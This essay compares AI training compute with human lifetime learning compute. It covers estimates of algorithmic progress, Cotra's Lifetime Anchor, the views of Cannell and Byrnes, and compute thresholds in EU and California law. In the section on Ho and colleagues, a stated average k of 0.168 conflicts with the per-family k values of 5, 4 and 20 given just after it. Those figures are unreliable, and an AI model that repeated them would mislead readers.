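The example assumes the model matches each specialist, but the time horizons suggest it doesn't. It may know the facts of 500 trades without being able to finish a month's work in any of them. Breadth also raises scores on benchmarks that reward knowledge, so a model can seem closer to an expert on those benchmarks than it would in the expert's job.

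### How quickly the compute for a given ability falls

Comparing runs from different years requires an estimate of how fast the compute needed for a fixed ability is falling. Ho and colleagues described each model's capability as

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and k for how much extra compute helps. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

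That figure depends heavily on k. Taken separately, the first two Llama families give k values of 5 and 4, and the third gives 20. Allowing for error in each estimate, Ho and colleagues put k between 1 and 50.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of the compute saved since GPT-4. GPT-5 is 1.05 units more capable than GPT-4, and reaching that level with GPT-4's methods would take exp(1.05 ÷ 0.168), or about 520, times as much compute as GPT-4 used, roughly 10^28 FLOP. The factor is 190 with the highest of the three values of k and 6,300 with the lowest.

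Other estimates disagree by more than that.

- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The published estimates it collects run from 1.1 to 300.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about 3 times a year, but from the falling price of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Training may have improved at a different rate.
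- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gets its high figure by tracking the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability.
- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6 times a year when the training data and the size of the model stay fixed.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold gain, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including text that larger models generate.

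The remaining gain may come from a few inventions that help more as runs get bigger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, mostly from the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data. A company that invented nothing after 2018 but kept training bigger transformers would therefore seem to improve its methods every year. However, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure depends on a long extrapolation.

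In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on one set of tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for fuller use of the chips and 8 for better data. These factors multiply to the right total, but the split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

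The comparison with people depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. If a developer pays experts to write better examples, the model needs less compute to reach a given score, but it doesn't learn more efficiently from each example.

### The lifetime anchor against the record

Cotra's Lifetime Anchor put the median requirement for transformative AI at 10^27 FLOP, using the methods of 2020. Grok 4, the largest training run of 2025 with a published compute estimate, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half that amount. Because methods have improved since 2020, Grok 4's compute is almost certainly equivalent to more than 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. Reaching 10^27 requires only a doubling of efficiency, or a gain of 15% a year for five years. The table converts Grok 4's compute into 2020 terms at several of the estimated rates of improvement.

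| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest estimate collected by Epoch AI | 1.6 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 1.6 | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 10 | 5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 240 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 7,800 | 4 × 10^30 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 100,000 | 5 × 10^31 |

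Only the first row falls short of 10^27 FLOP. At 3 times a year, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed that level around the end of 2023. At 10 times a year, Grok 4 also passes the 10^31 FLOP of Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, which she gave four times as much weight as her lifetime hypothesis. The last row may well overstate the gain, since it applies a guess at today's rate to the whole period.

AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is evidence against the anchor, but not decisive evidence, because Cotra spread her probability so widely. If her distribution were symmetrical, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, about two-thirds of it would lie below 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Since transformative AI hasn't arrived, the anchor's probability should fall from Cotra's 5% to about 2%, assuming the other hypotheses put no probability on its arriving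 this soon. The calculation also assumes that gains measured on benchmarks apply equally to a transformative model, which Cotra doubted, and that such a model would have had its effects immediately.

Alexander's review is mostly about a different mistake, an underestimate of how fast effective compute would grow. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected it to grow by about 3.6 times a year. A 2025 report card by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the true growth at 10.7 times, from 3.6 times as much compute and methods 3 times as efficient. Cotra had assumed that better methods would add only about 30% a year. She based that mainly on one study of image recognition and then lowered the figure. Alexander argues that researchers had already made the easy gains on that task. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI),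 meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, in 2030 instead of 2043.

Alexander also finds that the choice of anchors hardly affected Cotra's forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a model that keeps only a brain-scale anchor with tasks of hours to days gives nearly the same dates. The forecast's success or failure is therefore poor evidence about the Lifetime Anchor.

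### Ability follows lifetime compute

Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and AI hardware for many years, takes the comparison roughly at face value. In his model, a well-designed learner's ability depends mainly on how many operations it performs while learning, whether it is an animal or a machine. He ranked 17 systems by this number.

| System | Lifetime or training operations |
|---|---|
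| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a program that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| The language areas of the human cortex | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

His human figure is ten times the central one because he allows for chips that process idle connections as well as active ones. He sees the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that is larger, learns for longer, and uses language to access what earlier generations learned. In 2022, he extrapolated that machines would match people between 2026 and 2032, and he put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%.

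The order of the list is plausible, but a reader has to judge whether a Minecraft program is cleverer than a raven, and Cannell chose the examples himself. The pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person but lesser abilities, which Cannell attributes to its faster maturity and to the open ocean being a poor place to learn. Both explanations are reasonable, but with enough explanations like these the model could fit any animal.

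Grok 4 used 50 times Cannell's estimate of human lifetime learning compute, but it is not a general substitute for a person. This is consistent with his view, because he expected some new algorithms to be necessary. However, he also said that a project using several orders of magnitude more compute than the brain would be unlikely to be held back by a lack of compute. Runs of 10^28 FLOP or more that still produced models well short of human ability would therefore be much stronger evidence against him. GPT-5 is already a small difficulty for his view, since it outscored Grok 4 with a fraction of the compute.

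### Room for better software

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses human lifetime learning compute to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper assumes that human lifetime learning takes 10^24 FLOP and that training GPT-6 will take 10^29, by analogy with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 were as useful per operation as a person, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

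Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, because human learning is not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they learn nothing from much of what they see and hear, and evolution had to build brains out of living cells. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought calls the note rough and says it has limited confidence in the result.

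GPT-6 Astra probably used nearer 10^27 FLOP than 10^29, which reduces the first five orders of magnitude to three and lowers the midpoint of the total to 10. A higher brain estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s would lower the midpoint further, because it leaves a gap to Astra of one order of magnitude. The larger part of the total, the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, doesn't depend on any AI model, and no experiment provides direct evidence about it.

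Even if there is room for better methods, researchers may be slow to develop them. If the gains from new methods appear mainly in very large runs, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, improving software also requires more compute. Epoch AI also lists a July 2026 report on the difficulty of dividing research among millions of automated workers and combining their results.

### A missing algorithm

Byrnes instead thinks that if models have used hundreds of times a person's compute and still lack general intelligence, they have the wrong algorithm. In 2025 he guessed that AI with human ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch, and a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. A thousandth of PaLM's training compute is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or one four-hundredth of a human lifetime's compute.

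His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that has produced farming, science and rockets without any redesign. He doesn't expect scaling up language models to achieve this.

Some object that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that hard problems can have short solutions that take decades to find, and gives nuclear chain reactions and wheels on suitcases as examples of things that could have come earlier. Others object that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so a network with one byte per synapse would need 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. Byrnes would presumably deny that a machine needs one parameter per synapse.

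One reader put the cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025 at about $200,000 and expected it to fall to $30,000 within five years. More people can now afford to try new algorithms at the scale of a human lifetime, so someone is more likely to find a brain-like algorithm soon if one exists. If many people try over the next decade and nobody finds one, Byrnes's view will look much weaker.

### Learning more from less data

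A 2026 reply to Byrnes argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that closing the rest would take more compute than current models use. It first compares the data that people and machines need. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving companies need enormous amounts of practice, but the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience of objects, motion and other people. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads. In a 2018 experiment, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when the experimenters disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects.

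The reply also gives reasons to think that extra compute can replace data.

- A brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest language models are rumoured to have parameters, and larger networks need fewer examples to reach a given level.
- EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, builds an internal model of a game and plans inside it. With about two hours of play per game, its average score on 26 Atari games was 2.4 times the human baseline, though it beat the baseline on only 15 of them.
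- Training four times on the same text works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, and costs about the same compute.

Byrnes answered that the driving example still holds in a fair comparison, because nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it 18 years' worth of videos, games and books, add 30 hours in a car, and get a competent driver. The reply agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computers now in Tesla's cars.

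Byrnes also doubted that a child's rich sensory input explains much. More than 99% of it is visual, by his recollection, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people. He also objected to leaving imagined practice out of the count. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, played 40 million games against itself, and he would still count them all even if later work showed that only 100 had to be played outside its own model. People have to stop attending to the world to replay a memory, so the hours in a human lifetime already include the replay.

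He conceded that a brain could in principle be a gigantic language model that learns from little data because of its size, but thinks the neuroscience points elsewhere. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Training a network of 150 trillion parameters on an adult's billion tokens, at six FLOP per parameter per token, takes

6 × 1.5 × 10^14 × 10^9 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

which is one human lifetime. Adding everything the eyes send to the brain by age 12, about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 6 × 10^14 tokens at four bits each, raises the total to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. A brain handles that input on far less because most of its synapses are idle at any moment, and nobody has shown that a machine can learn as well while skipping as much. Data efficiency isn't Byrnes's main reason for expecting low requirements, in any case. He relies more on his estimate of the compute the brain uses.

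### Laws with compute thresholds

At the central brain estimate, the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP equals 10 human lifetimes of compute, and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models equals 100.

If Cannell is right, a compute threshold is a sensible way to find the most capable models, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP happens to equal his figure for a human brain. But a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A 10^25 FLOP run could match today's 10^26 FLOP run in about five years if methods improve 1.6 times a year, two years at 3 times and one year at 10 times. Forethought's estimate implies that methods could keep improving for a long time, so a fixed threshold would come to exempt very capable models unless legislators lowered it, which would bring in many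 more developers.

Byrnes thinks neither law would apply to the systems that worry him most. A run of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP is 1/4,000 of the EU's threshold, and he expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford one once the method was known. He thinks knowing where all the large data centres are and what they run would help only slightly. The 2026 reply, by contrast, concludes that if data efficiency requires more compute, the most capable systems will still come from large training runs that governments can find. It expresses less confidence about controlling how those systems are used, because a finished model might fit on a consumer graphics card.

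Regulators also need to know how much compute a developer used, and they can fall back on test scores when developers disclose too little. Epoch AI, for example, searched for large Chinese models among those that outscored models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. That kind of check will flag too many models as methods improve. The 10^26 FLOP threshold may already miss important models, since according to Anthropic it would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026.
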